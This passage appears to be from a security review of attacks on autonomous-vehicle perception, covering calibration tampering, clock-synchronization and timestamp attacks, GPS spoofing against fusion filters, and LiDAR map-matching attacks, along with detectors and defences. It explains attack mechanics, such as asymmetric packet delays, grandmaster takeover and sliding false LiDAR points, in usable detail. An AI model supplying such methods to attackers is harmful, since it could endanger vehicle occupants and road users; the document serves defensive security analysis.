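A car would not crash the way the drone did, because it stays on its wheels and can brake, whereas a drone needs inertial data hundreds of times a second to stay in the air. A self-driving car also usually has other sources for its position, and Erba and colleagues accept that an attacker would have to reach several sensors if they were separate and on independent connections. A likelier effect on a car is a subtler error in the motion correction of LiDAR sweeps. If the measured rotation rate were stuck at zero while the car turned at 20 degrees per second, a 100-millisecond sweep would remain twisted by up to two degrees. This follows from the design, and *ConfuSense* includes no experiment on it.

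*ConfuSense* is also only loosely an attack on calibration, because the researchers suspended or slowed the sensor without changing its calibration values. It does show that attackers can target a setting stored inside a sensor, outside the files that a security review would normally list.

The most thorough fix is a sensor that authenticates commands or accepts settings only at start-up, but that requires new chips. On existing hardware, the computer can periodically read the settings back and restore them. ArduPilot already does this for some sensors to guard against dips in the power supply, but its check runs only when new data arrive, so it never runs on a suspended sensor. Erba and colleagues propose running the check whether or not new data arrive, which would add traffic on the wires.

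### Steering an online estimator from outside

The remaining route is the most worrying in principle because it needs no access to the vehicle. The attacker would arrange objects or signals so that the features match best at a wrong calibration T. If the false features add a slope g to the objective at the correct calibration, the minimum moves by roughly −H⁻¹g, where H is the objective's Hessian. A small g therefore has a large effect in exactly the directions that the scene constrains poorly.

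No published attack appears to have manipulated a road vehicle's online extrinsic calibration. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists 34 known types of sensor attack and proposes 12 more, and none of them corrupts extrinsic calibration. The survey excludes attacks over a network, so it would not have included tampering with a calibration file, but its scope does include attacks that use biased scenes or signals.

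Some of the attacks it does list are similar to an attack on calibration. Researchers have used nearly invisible printed patches to corrupt the position and map that a vehicle computes from camera images. Others used a single flashlight or patch at the roadside to corrupt a map that a vehicle was building as it drove. Online calibration also estimates geometry from whatever is around the vehicle, so there is no obvious reason why it should be immune.

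Averaging is probably the biggest practical obstacle. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an estimator that discards any prediction with an uncertainty above 0.3 degrees, takes a weighted average of the rest over five seconds, and then updates the extrinsic rotation. At 20 metres per second, a car would cover 100 metres in five seconds, and 3.6 kilometres in Borer and colleagues' three-minute stretch. A single roadside object could affect only a small part of the data, so the attacker would need something that stays in view or appears repeatedly.

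Confidence checks are a weaker obstacle. They should reject a scene with too little structure, because the peak in mutual information would be flat. But Borer and colleagues compute their three confidence measures from the same images and LiDAR points as the calibration, so false features could satisfy all three if they were strong and consistent enough to produce a sharp peak in the wrong place.

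An attack on online calibration is therefore an inferred risk for now. Researchers have shown that online estimators make errors of a degree or more in scenes poorly suited to calibration and after someone has moved a sensor, with no adversary involved. The absence of a published attack is only mildly reassuring, because few security researchers have worked on calibration and a tampered value looks just like ordinary drift. If an attack succeeded and the vehicle saved the result, the error could persist after the vehicle left the scene that caused it.

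### Detecting a wrong calibration

Detecting a wrong calibration is easier than computing the right one, and a detector can respond to a moved sensor or a false calibration file as readily as to drift. In *Online LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Parameters Self-checking*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained a network to say whether a calibration is correct, and *Cal or No Cal?* improves on that idea.

The method in *Cal or No Cal?* projects the LiDAR points onto the image and passes the image and the projected points through two small networks. Training adjusts these networks to minimize, on average over the picture,

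(1 − y) D² + y · max(0, m − D)²

where D is the distance between the image feature and the LiDAR feature at the same place, y is 0 for a calibrated pair and 1 for a miscalibrated one, and m is a fixed margin. Features that belong together end up close to each other, and features from misaligned data end up at least m apart. A classifier then learns to tell the two cases apart.

Tahiraj and colleagues trained the detector on 39,011 frames from KITTI with random calibration errors and tested it on another 4,541. It caught 98.2% of cases that combined rotation errors of 0.5 to 1 degree with position errors of 10 to 20 centimetres, and 98.0% of cases with the rotation errors alone. It raised no false alarms. A later version of Wei and colleagues' method caught slightly more of the combined errors, 99.1%, but 8% of its alarms were false. The new detector takes 27 milliseconds per frame, though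 on a data-centre processor. It also caught 88% of intrinsic errors of 3 to 5%, a type of error absent from its training data.

These results are strong, but the test frames come from a single recording of about seven and a half minutes, so the absence of false alarms is little evidence that there would be none in a year of driving. The detector also compares only the camera with the LiDAR. It would miss a change to the file that specifies where the whole sensor kit sits on the vehicle, because the two sensors would still agree.

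*FlowCalib* addresses that second gap by comparing the LiDAR with the vehicle's motion. A yaw error makes stationary objects, like the stopped car in the earlier example, seem to drift sideways. If the error is one degree, they drift about 3.5 centimetres over two metres of driving. The software estimates how each LiDAR point moves between sweeps, and a neural network checks for this kind of bias across the scene.

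On nuScenes, Tahiraj and colleagues' detector was right in 81% of cases. It found 90% of rotation errors between 2 and 5 degrees, and 80% of those between 0.5 and 2 degrees. It found 96% of errors in yaw alone and 93% in roll alone, but only 25% in pitch alone. Pitch errors are harder to detect because they move all the points up or down in much the same way, so an adversary who knew this would choose pitch.

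False alarms are a bigger problem for everyday use. The detector wrongly flagged 187 of 714 correctly aligned samples, or 26%. At two samples a second, a car with correctly aligned sensors would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, so a usable system would have to combine many samples before acting. The tests also used the dataset's hand-made labels to remove moving objects, which a car on the road would have to identify without such labels.

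Both teams tested their detectors on random errors. Neither tested against an adaptive adversary, who knows how the detector works and chooses errors to evade it. Even *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026), which is about when a vehicle should accept an automatic correction, uses synthetic drift.

The simplest adaptive strategy is to keep the calibration error small. *Cal or No Cal?* counts rotation errors of up to 0.3 degrees as calibrated in training and has no test results between 0.1 and 0.5 degrees, while *FlowCalib* treats anything up to 0.4 degrees as aligned. An error of 0.4 degrees shifts the apparent position of a car 100 metres away by 0.7 metres, just inside the 0.8-metre margin, and that of a car 50 metres away by half as much. A detector that reliably caught all larger errors would therefore remove much of what an attacker could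 gain from a false yaw angle. It is still unknown whether these detectors would catch larger errors chosen to evade them.

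## Can an attacker shift the vehicle's sense of time?

A vehicle's clocks drift, so its network corrects them several times a second using messages from another computer. An attacker who forges or delays those messages can shift a sensor's clock, and the sensor then puts the wrong time on otherwise accurate data.

### How two clocks agree

gPTP is a version of the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which compares two clocks by sending a message in each direction. The grandmaster sends the first message at time t1 by its own clock, and the sensor's computer receives it at t2 by its clock. The computer sends a reply at t3, which reaches the grandmaster at t4. Finkenzeller, Butowski and colleagues (2024), in *PTPsec*, give the computer's offset from the grandmaster as

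offset = ((t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)) / 2

Suppose the sensor's clock is 3 microseconds ahead and every message takes 5 microseconds. The first message seems to take 8 microseconds and the reply seems to take 2. Half the difference is 3 microseconds, so the computer sets the sensor's clock back by that amount, which is correct.

Suppose an attacker delays the first message by 4 microseconds. The message then seems to take 12 microseconds, the calculated offset is 5, and the computer sets its clock back 2 microseconds too far. In general, an extra delay d in one direction shifts the clock by d/2. The sensor's clock ends up behind if the delay is on the way to the sensor, and ahead if it is on the way back.

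The four timestamps don't reveal the attack. The computer would get the same readings of 12 and 2 microseconds if its clock really were 5 microseconds ahead and each message took 7. There are three unknowns (the offset and the two delays) but only two measurements, so PTP assumes that the delays are equal. *Cyber-attack on Packet-Based Time Synchronization Protocols* (Barreto, Suresh and Le Boudec, 2016) cites a proof that no protocol of this kind can measure the difference between the two delays by itself. Encryption and signatures don't help, because the attacker changes nothing inside the messages.

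Barreto and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic on a laboratory network that normally keeps clocks within a nanosecond of each other. Delaying messages in one direction by about 4.98 microseconds shifted the clock by 2.468 microseconds, ahead or behind depending on which direction was delayed. The measurements matched the predictions to within a nanosecond, and the shift triggered no warning. The software that adjusts a clock limits how fast the clock can change, so a large jump might set off an alarm, but an attacker can increase the delay gradually to avoid this.

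The researchers had electricity grids in mind, where a few microseconds matter. A car at 30 metres per second moves less than a tenth of a millimetre in that time. An attacker would have to delay messages in one direction by 100 milliseconds to shift the clock by 50 milliseconds, enough to misplace a stationary object by 1.5 metres at that speed. The computer can still correctly calculate the average of the two delays, which would rise to about 50 milliseconds on a network whose cables are only a few metres long. The clock error can never exceed this average, because the error is half the difference between the two delays and the average is half their sum. If a car stopped synchronizing whenever the average exceeded one millisecond, the attack could shift the clock by no more than a millisecond, or 3 centimetres of travel.

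That protection is weaker with gPTP, which measures the delay of each link through a separate exchange of messages. An attacker who delays only the messages that carry the time shifts the clock by the full delay, and the measured link delay looks normal. Barreto and colleagues describe another way to evade monitoring. An insider adds equal delays in both directions during maintenance and later moves all of the delay to one direction, so the round-trip time doesn't change. A monitor that looks for changes in the round-trip time would miss this, but a fixed limit on that time would still catch delays large enough to matter to a car.

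### Genuine data with the wrong time

Fusion software matches camera frames to LiDAR sweeps by timestamp alone. It takes the closest pair and accepts it if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

where t_C and t_L are the two timestamps and τ is a fixed tolerance. Suppose both sensors record every 100 milliseconds and the LiDAR's clock is 100 milliseconds ahead. The sweep captured at 200 milliseconds has a timestamp of 300, so the software pairs it with the camera frame captured at 300. The timestamps differ by zero and the true capture times by 100 milliseconds.

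Shahriar and colleagues call their attack on this matching step DejaVu. The attacker can break any of the three trust assumptions described earlier by corrupting clock synchronization, writing false timestamps on a sensor's own computer, or posing as a sensor and resending old data with new timestamps. Posing as a sensor is possible because ROS 2, Autoware's messaging software, doesn't authenticate senders by default.

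The researchers tested the clock synchronization attack on an automotive Ethernet testbed with four small computers. Three acted as the camera, LiDAR and fusion computer and replayed recordings from KITTI, and the fourth was the attacker's. PTP lets the devices on a network elect the best clock as grandmaster, and the attacker's computer won the election by advertising a better clock than the others. It then repeatedly set the network's time back.

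The sensors briefly stopped sending data after each clock step, because the messaging software does not allow a timestamp earlier than the last one. The camera and LiDAR then resumed at different moments. The fusion computer kept accepting pairs whose timestamps were within its 100-millisecond tolerance, although the gap between their true capture times had risen sharply.

A carmaker could prevent this takeover by assigning the grandmaster permanently, since it knows in advance which computers are on the network. The attacker would then have to imitate the grandmaster's messages or compromise the grandmaster itself.

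In *SoK: State of the time*, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) describe an attacker who controls a computer's operating system, keeps several copies of the system clock running at different rates, and gives each sensor's software a different one. Secure synchronization wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker changes the time after synchronization has finished. They work through the scenario but report no measurements from a vehicle. They argue that it makes perception easier to attack, since the attacker doesn't need to know machine learning or be near the car.

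### What late data does to detectors and trackers

Shahriar and colleagues measured the damage by delaying one or both sensor streams in recorded driving data and running existing models on the result. With MVXNet, a camera–LiDAR detector tested on KITTI, delaying the LiDAR by one frame cut the mAP for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, the 88.5% fall mentioned earlier, and the mAP for pedestrians from 87.6 to 34.2. Delaying the camera by as many as five frames made almost no difference.

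BEVFusion, tested on nuScenes, also depended more on the LiDAR than on the camera. Its mAP for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when the LiDAR was one frame late, but by only 7.4% when the camera was. When both were one frame late, it fell to 9.6.

The score may mostly measure lateness, which would explain that last result better than disagreement between the sensors, because two equally late sensors agree with each other. Late data show accurately where cars used to be, but the benchmark compares this with where they are now. These figures therefore combine the effects of mismatched sensors and late data, and the second may well be larger.

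Tracking showed a different pattern when Shahriar and colleagues tested MMF-JDT, a model that detects and tracks objects together, on KITTI. A camera delay of three frames cut multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) for cars by 73%. MOTA starts at 100% and falls with each missed object, false object or switched identity. The researchers suggest that the tracker depends on the camera because images contain more of the detail needed to recognize the same car again.

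When both sensors were late by the same five frames, the tracking score MOTA fell by only 1.4%, but random delays of up to five frames in each sensor cut it by 60.5%. MOTA apparently falls much more when the sensors' data are mismatched or out of order than when they are consistent but late. The equal delay could still be dangerous, because five frames are half a second in KITTI, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time.

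The researchers tested the effect on driving by attacking Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo. They impersonated the vehicle's three LiDARs and replayed old sweeps with fresh timestamps. In one case, the car missed an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Localization also drifted, and the car could leave its lane or hit a kerb.

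These examples show what can happen but don't indicate how often an attack would succeed. The simulated car's only camera was for traffic lights, so old LiDAR data probably caused the crash, with little contribution from a mismatch between camera and LiDAR. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a real vehicle, that the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the system, and that ordinary variation in network delays could make the attack harder to control.

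### An attacker who only delays packets

Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, consider a weaker attacker who can delay messages but not forge or alter them. Every packet therefore passes message authentication. The delay is enough to desynchronize fusion software that uses the latest data from each sensor. If the software reads timestamps, the timestamps reveal the delay, so the attacker also has to shift the clocks.

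The researchers put together four driving sequences from KITTI: city traffic at about 50 kilometres an hour, a long left turn at 30 past parked cars, a motorway at 100, and a residential street below 30. They then tested four detectors that each combine camera and LiDAR data at a different stage, delaying one sensor at a time. The table gives recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, averaged over the four sequences.

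| Detector | How it combines the sensors | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Early: raw data | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| EPNet | Deep: extracted features | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| CLOCs | Late: finished object proposals | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Frustum ConvNet | Multi-stage: one sensor filters the other | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Most of the loss comes with the first 200 milliseconds, and longer delays often add little. The scoring explains much of this. A detection counts only if its box and the true box overlap by more than half of their combined volume. If a box for a car 4.5 metres long is x metres too far forward, the overlap is (4.5 − x)/(4.5 + x), which falls to one half when x is 1.5 metres. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers 1.7 metres in 200 milliseconds. A recall near zero can therefore mean that the detector found nearly every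 car but placed each one a couple of metres from its true position, which is still dangerous.

A few scores rise as the delay grows. When the camera was delayed on the motorway, EPNet's recall fell to 0.55 at 400 milliseconds but recovered to 0.79 at 1.6 seconds. Finkenzeller and colleagues explain that by then a different car can have reached the same place, and a detector that doesn't track identities will treat the two as one. They had expected larger losses in scenes with more movement, but the results did not clearly show this.

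Both studies found that late LiDAR data usually harm detection more than late camera data. Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that defenders should prioritize the LiDAR. That advice is reasonable for detectors such as EPNet, MVXNet and BEVFusion, but CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet did about equally badly whichever sensor was late. A detector that needs the camera to confirm an object can discard a correct LiDAR detection when the camera data are late.

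The studies disagree about early fusion. Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that it is more robust, because the model can draw on all the raw data. They base this on one detector, VirConv-L, whose result is suspiciously good. Its recall was still 0.85 in the left turn when the LiDAR data was 1.6 seconds late, by which time the car had moved about 13 metres. Shahriar and colleagues found that late LiDAR data cut the score for cars even more for MVXNet, which they class as early fusion, than for BEVFusion.

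One possible reason is that VirConv-L adds artificial 3D points, which a separate network derives from the camera image, usually with help from LiDAR data. If those points were up to date while the LiDAR was late, the detector would still have had accurate distances. It would therefore be premature to choose early fusion as a security measure.

Both studies mostly shifted recorded frames, and neither ran its detectors on data from vehicles with attacked clocks. Shifting frames is a fair way to measure the effect of a delay, but it assumes that the attacker can cause that delay. By the d/2 rule, an attacker who can only delay packets would need a one-way delay of 400 milliseconds to shift a clock by 200 milliseconds. Attacks that replace the grandmaster or forge timestamps can produce errors of that size much more easily, and authentication can stop at least some of these attacks.

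### Delays inside the computer

Data can also go stale when every clock is right and the network delivers on time. Perception and control programs have to finish within fixed times, but they share processors and memory with other programs. In 2021 Li, Wang and Zhang described an attack called Chronos that exploits this. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack lets a program without special privileges disturb time-sensitive perception and control just by competing for resources the driving software needs, without exploiting any software vulnerability.

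Small delays can affect software that estimates position and builds a map at the same time. Finkenzeller and colleagues cite experiments in which delays of up to 20 milliseconds in camera and inertial data degraded the estimated path.

Securing the clock does not protect against this delay. A correct timestamp still shows how old the data are, so the driving software could notice the delay if it checked their age just before using them. Preventing the delay requires changing how the computer shares its resources, for example by reserving processor time and memory for the driving programs.

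### Protecting the clocks and timestamps

Authenticated time synchronization, which Finkenzeller and colleagues recommend, is the first step. It prevents a computer without the right key from posing as the grandmaster or altering the time in a message. An attacker can still delay a genuine message, and a compromised grandmaster can still send false times because it has a valid key.

*PTPsec* addresses the delays by adding a second route between the two clocks. It times one message that goes out by the normal route and returns by the second, and another that travels the loop in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, the attacked route takes 9 microseconds towards the sensor and 5 back. If the second route takes 6 each way, the loops take 9 + 6 = 15 and 6 + 5 = 11 microseconds. The difference of 4 is the attacker's delay, and half of it is the correction the clock needs. Each loop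 starts and ends at the same clock, so the two clocks don't need to be synchronized for the measurement to work.

On a hardware testbed, the method detected and corrected every attack the researchers tried, including delays that grew gradually. It needs at least one extra route that shares no link with the normal one and has equal delays in both directions, and none of the participating computers can be compromised. An attacker who controls both routes can add the same delay towards the sensor on each, so that the loop times match. A sensor with a single cable has no second route, so a carmaker would have to add wiring. That seems hard to justify for detecting delays of microseconds when only delays of milliseconds affect the driving.

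Freshness checks need fewer resources. A receiver can compare each timestamp with its own clock when the message arrives. In the earlier example, the LiDAR sweep captured at 200 milliseconds but stamped 300 would arrive before the time on its stamp, so the receiver could reject it. A packet that an attacker has delayed has an old timestamp when it arrives. To pass the check, an attacker has to either delay the data and move the sensor's clock ahead by about the same amount, or shift the receiver's clock.

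Shahriar and colleagues propose using signed timestamps from the sensor's hardware, together with sequence numbers that only increase. These would have stopped the impostor in their Autoware simulation, because it didn't have any sensor's key. They wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the sensor's computer and can get a false time signed.

A freshness check also can't be very strict, because data arrive late in ordinary driving. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) examined a 30-minute log from a Zoox robotaxi in a busy scene. Its cameras and LiDARs captured data in sync, but processing and transmission sometimes delayed one sensor's data by a full frame, or 100 milliseconds. A limit tight enough to exclude every one-frame delay would reject good data when traffic was heaviest.

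A defender can also look for signs of a wrong time in the data themselves. Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector on how similar camera and LiDAR features normally are over three consecutive messages. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives an attacked sample a higher alarm score than a normal one. The AUC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes for constant attacks, and 0.92 on KITTI and 0.88 on nuScenes for random attacks.

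An AUC of 0.88 is poor for a check that runs ten times a second. The researchers warn that the detector may fail in unfamiliar surroundings or against an attacker who adapts to it. They also trained it on the first half of the same test data they used to evaluate it, so it would probably perform worse on a new road.

### Coping with late data

Since some lateness is unavoidable, Fan and colleagues trained a detector to tolerate it. They gave the detector the difference between each LiDAR or radar point's timestamp and the camera's. They also added training data, equal to 1.25% of the original, in which one sensor was up to a frame late.

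They tested the detector with the camera always 100 milliseconds late and reported F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of detections that are correct. With ordinary training, the delay reduced F1 from 52.8% to 36.6% for cars and from 28.2% to 6.3% for pedestrians. With the extra training, the scores under the same delay were 52.1% and 26.8%, and performance on synchronized data hardly changed. Part of the original loss may have come from time differences that were absent from the ordinary detector's training data, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the problem.

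The ordinary detector scored 52.9% for cars and 30.1% for pedestrians without the camera, which was better than it did with late camera data. Fan and colleagues therefore suggest using data that is up to, for example, 150 milliseconds late and ignoring the sensor when the delay is longer. This works less well for the LiDAR, because losing it harms detection much more than losing the camera.

The method has an obvious gap as a defence against attacks because its detector relies on timestamps to determine how late the data are. If an attacker makes old data look current, the time difference is close to zero and the detector treats the data as simultaneous. The extra training might still help a little, but Fan and colleagues tested only genuine timestamps.

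A carmaker also needs to know how much misalignment its system can take. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, call a system robust if

M(T) ≤ Δ implies E ≤ ε

for every possible set of capture times T. Here M is the misalignment, E is the error in the output, and Δ and ε are limits chosen by the designer. A carmaker might require, for example, that 10 milliseconds of misalignment never move an object by more than half a metre.

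M is harder to define than it looks, because sensors often capture data at different times on purpose. If a system combines a LiDAR sweep with the camera frames 100 milliseconds before and after it, an older definition reports 100 milliseconds of misalignment even when everything works perfectly. Kuhse and colleagues let the designer list the intended relationships, which they call an alignment set. For this system one entry would be

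t_LiDAR = ½ t_camera1 + ½ t_camera2

and the misalignment is the amount by which the actual times depart from it.

Researchers tested a detection method based on Autoware's with 77,500 combinations of capture times from KITTI. When each sample was within 100 milliseconds of its intended time, the detected positions of objects shifted by 0.25 metres on average compared with perfect timing, and by 3.5 metres in the worst case. An attacker would aim for the worst case, so the average is of little use for security. The 3.5 metres is the largest error in a random sample, so a deliberate search might find a larger one.

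The choice of alignment set also affects whether the measure detects an attack. A relative set compares the sensors only with each other, so it shows no misalignment if all their clocks shift together. An anchored set compares each sensor with a fixed intended time. Kuhse and colleagues simulated an 8.5-minute drive in which all the clocks slipped by 10 milliseconds every 30 seconds. Under the anchored set, the average position error rose from 0.12 to 0.67 metres. Under the relative set, it stayed at 0.41 metres, even though by the end the car was using data more than a tenth of a second off the intended time.

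The anchored set is better for security, but it needs a reference clock that the attacker hasn't shifted. Shahriar and colleagues suggest combining network time with local hardware clocks and satellite time. However, Nasrullah and Anwar explain that a satellite receiver calculates its position and clock offset from the same signals, so a spoofed signal can corrupt both at once.

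## Can an attacker move the vehicle's estimate of its own position?

Attackers regularly spoof satellite positions at sea. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. A self-driving car is a harder target than a ship that steers by satellite, because the car combines satellite positions with LiDAR map matching and inertial data. The attacker has to move the combined estimate, and a false satellite position may move it by a metre or hardly at all, depending on the moment.

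### Why fusion usually resists a false position

For a single coordinate, a Kalman filter's update is

x_new = x + K (z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

Here x is the predicted position, z is the measured position, and P and R are their variances, or expected squared errors. The gain K is the fraction of the innovation, z − x, that the filter adds to x to get the new estimate.

Suppose the satellite position has a variance R of 1 m² and an attacker shifts it 2 metres to one side. While map matching works well, the prediction might have an expected error of 10 centimetres, so its variance P is 0.01 m². The gain is then about 0.01, and the false position moves the estimate by 2 centimetres. If P has risen to 1 m², the gain is 0.5 and the same false position moves the estimate by 1 metre.

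Filters usually discard outliers as well. A common test rejects a measurement if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841

which for one coordinate means a difference of about two standard deviations. When P is 0.01 m², the limit is 1.97 metres, so the filter would narrowly reject the attacker's 2-metre shift and the estimate would not move even the 2 centimetres. When P is 1 m², the limit rises to 2.77 metres and the shift passes. An attacker therefore gains twice when the filter loses confidence in its other sources: false positions get more weight, and larger ones pass the test.

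The test can even exclude the correct source. Each accepted measurement, true or false, lowers P to (1 − K)P. If P has fallen to 0.05 m² and the map matcher's variance is 0.01 m², the filter rejects any map-matching position more than 48 centimetres from its prediction. If false satellite positions have moved the estimate further than that, the filter discards the correct positions and keeps the false ones. Shen and colleagues, who were the first to study this, call it the take-over effect.

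### FusionRipper

The researchers worked mainly with Apollo's filter, which normally has an error of about 5 centimetres. It receives a satellite position once a second and a LiDAR position five times a second, so correct positions greatly outnumber false ones. For each ten-second window in a four-minute recorded drive, the researchers searched exhaustively for the false satellite positions that would move the estimate furthest. In 76% of the windows, even these could not move it by 0.9 metres, the distance that would put a car off a local road. In 14% of the windows they moved it by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially as the satellite positions came to dominate the estimate. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the largest error was less than 8 centimetres.

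Windows tended to be vulnerable when P was high at the start and the map matcher reported high uncertainty. Ordinary sensor noise and matching errors cause these conditions, and an attacker outside the car cannot see these values or control when they rise. In Shen and colleagues' attack, FusionRipper, the attacker infers a vulnerable window from the car's visible drift in its lane and exploits it before the filter recovers.

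They tested the attack on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a Korean dataset. When the attack could last two minutes, it moved the estimate far enough to put the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points in every drive. It moved the estimate far enough to put the car on the wrong side of the road, which takes an error of about 2.4 metres on a local road and 2.9 on a motorway, from at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. On the Apollo drive, random false positions put the car off the road 3.7% of the time and on the wrong side 0.2% of the time. Fusion seems to protect a car against crude spoofing, and probably against wide-area interference not aimed at that car.

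The 97% and 91.3% are best cases, because the researchers tried many combinations of attack settings on each drive and reported the most successful one. A real attacker would not know that combination in advance. When the researchers chose the settings using four of the Korean drives and tested them on the fifth, average success was 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for reaching the wrong side of the road. These figures are fairer, but they assume the attacker has already made trial runs against the same model of car.

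The Korean drives also lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR matching needs, so the researchers used the car's true position instead and gave it the typical uncertainty from the Apollo drive. They argue that this made the attack harder, since a real map matcher makes mistakes that an attacker can exploit. That is plausible, but the results depend partly on an uncertainty value taken from another car.

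A larger doubt concerns the spoofing itself, which the researchers simulated by changing the satellite-based positions in the recordings. They assumed that an attacker following the car could set the false position to within about 6 centimetres of the intended point. With errors three times as large, success on the Apollo drive fell to 84.3% and 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues say that satellite spoofing is usually precise only to within metres, well outside the range tested, and that the main bottleneck is maintaining the false signal. If they are right, FusionRipper would do much worse on a road than in the recordings.

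The rest of the driving software did little to stop the attack. With Apollo's steering control added to the recorded drive, success rates stayed at 97.0% and 93.9%. The car hit a road barrier in one simulation of the complete system and a stop sign in the other. Shen and colleagues did not test the attack on a real car, because of the cost and the legal restrictions on transmitting false satellite signals.

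It is also unclear how far the result extends to other companies' cars. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one the researchers could obtain. They also tried two research filters, and FusionRipper succeeded every time, but random false positions also pushed the estimate off the road in more than 95% of attempts. Those filters had errors of one to two metres before any attack. A filter that is accurate in ordinary driving is apparently much harder to spoof, and robotaxi companies have good reasons to build one even apart from spoofing.

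### Moving the LiDAR's match

FusionRipper has to wait for a moment when LiDAR map matching is weak. Later studies have attacked the matching directly.

Autoware's map matcher uses the normal distributions transform (NDT), which divides the stored map into cells and describes the points in each cell by a normal distribution. The matcher then adjusts the car's pose until the points of the current sweep fit these distributions as well as possible. It ignores points with no mapped cell nearby, so a false object in the middle of the road has no effect on the match, however many points it contains.

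Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called Adversarial NDT Drift in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper. It exploits the way a vehicle estimates its position by matching lidar sweeps to a map. False points count toward the match when they coincide with a mapped wall or pole, and if they slide slowly along the road, the best match slides with them. Each match starts from the previous estimate, so a small error in one sweep carries over into the next. Once the error is large, the matcher may not recover even after the false points disappear, because it keeps starting its search in the wrong place.

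The researchers simulated the attack on Autoware with the car stopped at a traffic light. The table gives the largest position error in each scene, averaged over five trials. The point counts are low because the software first thins each sweep to one point per three-metre cube.

| Simulated scene | False points | Error with LiDAR matching alone | Error with speed and inertial data added |
|---|---|---|---|
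| Tall buildings | 72 of 592 | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
| One- and two-storey buildings | 28 of 306 | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
| Country road with a cottage | 5 of 305 | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Country road with two poles | 6 of 297 | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

Open country is the easiest place to attack because there is little else for the LiDAR to match. Five points out of 305 were enough to move the estimate by 12 metres. Buildings help, but when a parked truck blocked the LiDAR's view of one, the error was again almost 9 metres.

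The errors with speed and inertial data are surprisingly large, given that the simulated car was standing still and its speed data were accurate. A rule that freezes the position while the wheels are stopped would have prevented them. Apollo's filter has a similar feature, which Shen and colleagues list among the likely reasons for its accuracy. But such a rule helps only while the car is stationary, and the attack also worked when the car was going through turns.

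In those tests, the position error was along the road. With an error of 4.9 metres, the car turned right too early and entered the opposing lane. With an error of 6.4 metres, it turned left onto the pavement, where its obstacle detection stopped it in front of guardrails and vegetation. In both cases, the car ignored the traffic light because the estimate had placed it beyond the stop line. A car that relies on a map for its stop lines and turning points also needs an accurate estimate of how far along the road it is, although much of the concern about localization is with sideways errors.

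Tanaka and colleagues inserted the false points in a simulator. They cite earlier experiments in which lasers injected points across an arc of 83 degrees, wider than the 20 to 31 degrees their attack needs. Those experiments show that the arc is wide enough, but not that an attacker could make a 40-metre stretch of false wall slide smoothly for over a minute, as two of the scenes required.

Hiding real features is physically simpler than adding false ones. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) hides roadside objects by covering them with material that absorbs the LiDAR's light. The paper mainly attacks three neural networks that align one LiDAR sweep with another. Such a network gives each matched pair of points a confidence score, and the attack hides the places with the highest scores. In tests on KITTI, the average position error of the most robust network, GeoTransformer,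 rose from 7 to 68 centimetres under the heaviest attack. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen places did less damage.

Their physical test produced a much larger error. A single covered area raised GeoTransformer's error from 0.13 to 5.95 metres, and the network estimated almost no movement although the vehicle had moved. However, this result comes from one pair of sweeps, which the researchers chose because it looked vulnerable. They also trained the network on data from a 64-beam LiDAR but ran it on data from a 16-beam one, with no satellite or inertial data to correct its estimate.

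Lao and colleagues say that current driving platforms don't use neural networks for localization, so their test on Autoware is more relevant to cars. They removed six areas from the LiDAR data at a crossroads and measured position errors of 0.28 metres at one point and 0.5 metres further on. After the car left the area, satellite positions gradually corrected the estimate. Half a metre is more than half of the free space beside a car in its lane, but far less than the 5.95 metres in the physical test.

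The strongest evidence from real hardware comes from *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), which used a laser to attack simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) programs. These programs build a map while estimating the vehicle's position in it. Earlier attacks injected a curved false wall at a fixed distance and worked mainly in places with few distinct features, because elsewhere the real surroundings outweighed the false points. *D-SLAMSpoof* instead injects a flat or corner-shaped wall, whose points all pull the match in a similar direction, and varies its distance from sweep to sweep. Matching programs ignore pairs of points that are too far apart, and the effect was greatest when the wall moved just less than that limit between sweeps.

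In simulations with recorded data from a university campus, the researchers counted an attack as successful if it caused an error of at least 3 metres. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average across three SLAM programs, compared with 22.8% for the fixed wall. In an indoor test with a real laser and a sensor rig like a mobile robot's, success was close to 100%. The researchers got that figure by running each program 100 times on the same recorded data with different random seeds, so it shows that the programs failed reliably on those recordings, not that 100 separate attacks succeeded.

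A robotaxi would probably be harder to mislead than the rig, because it can compare the LiDAR data with a stored map and with satellite positions. Of these three studies, only Tanaka and colleagues tested a victim driven by a full self-driving system, and their test did not include a physical attack. LiDAR localization is vulnerable in principle, but it is still unknown how large an error an attacker could cause in a production car in traffic.

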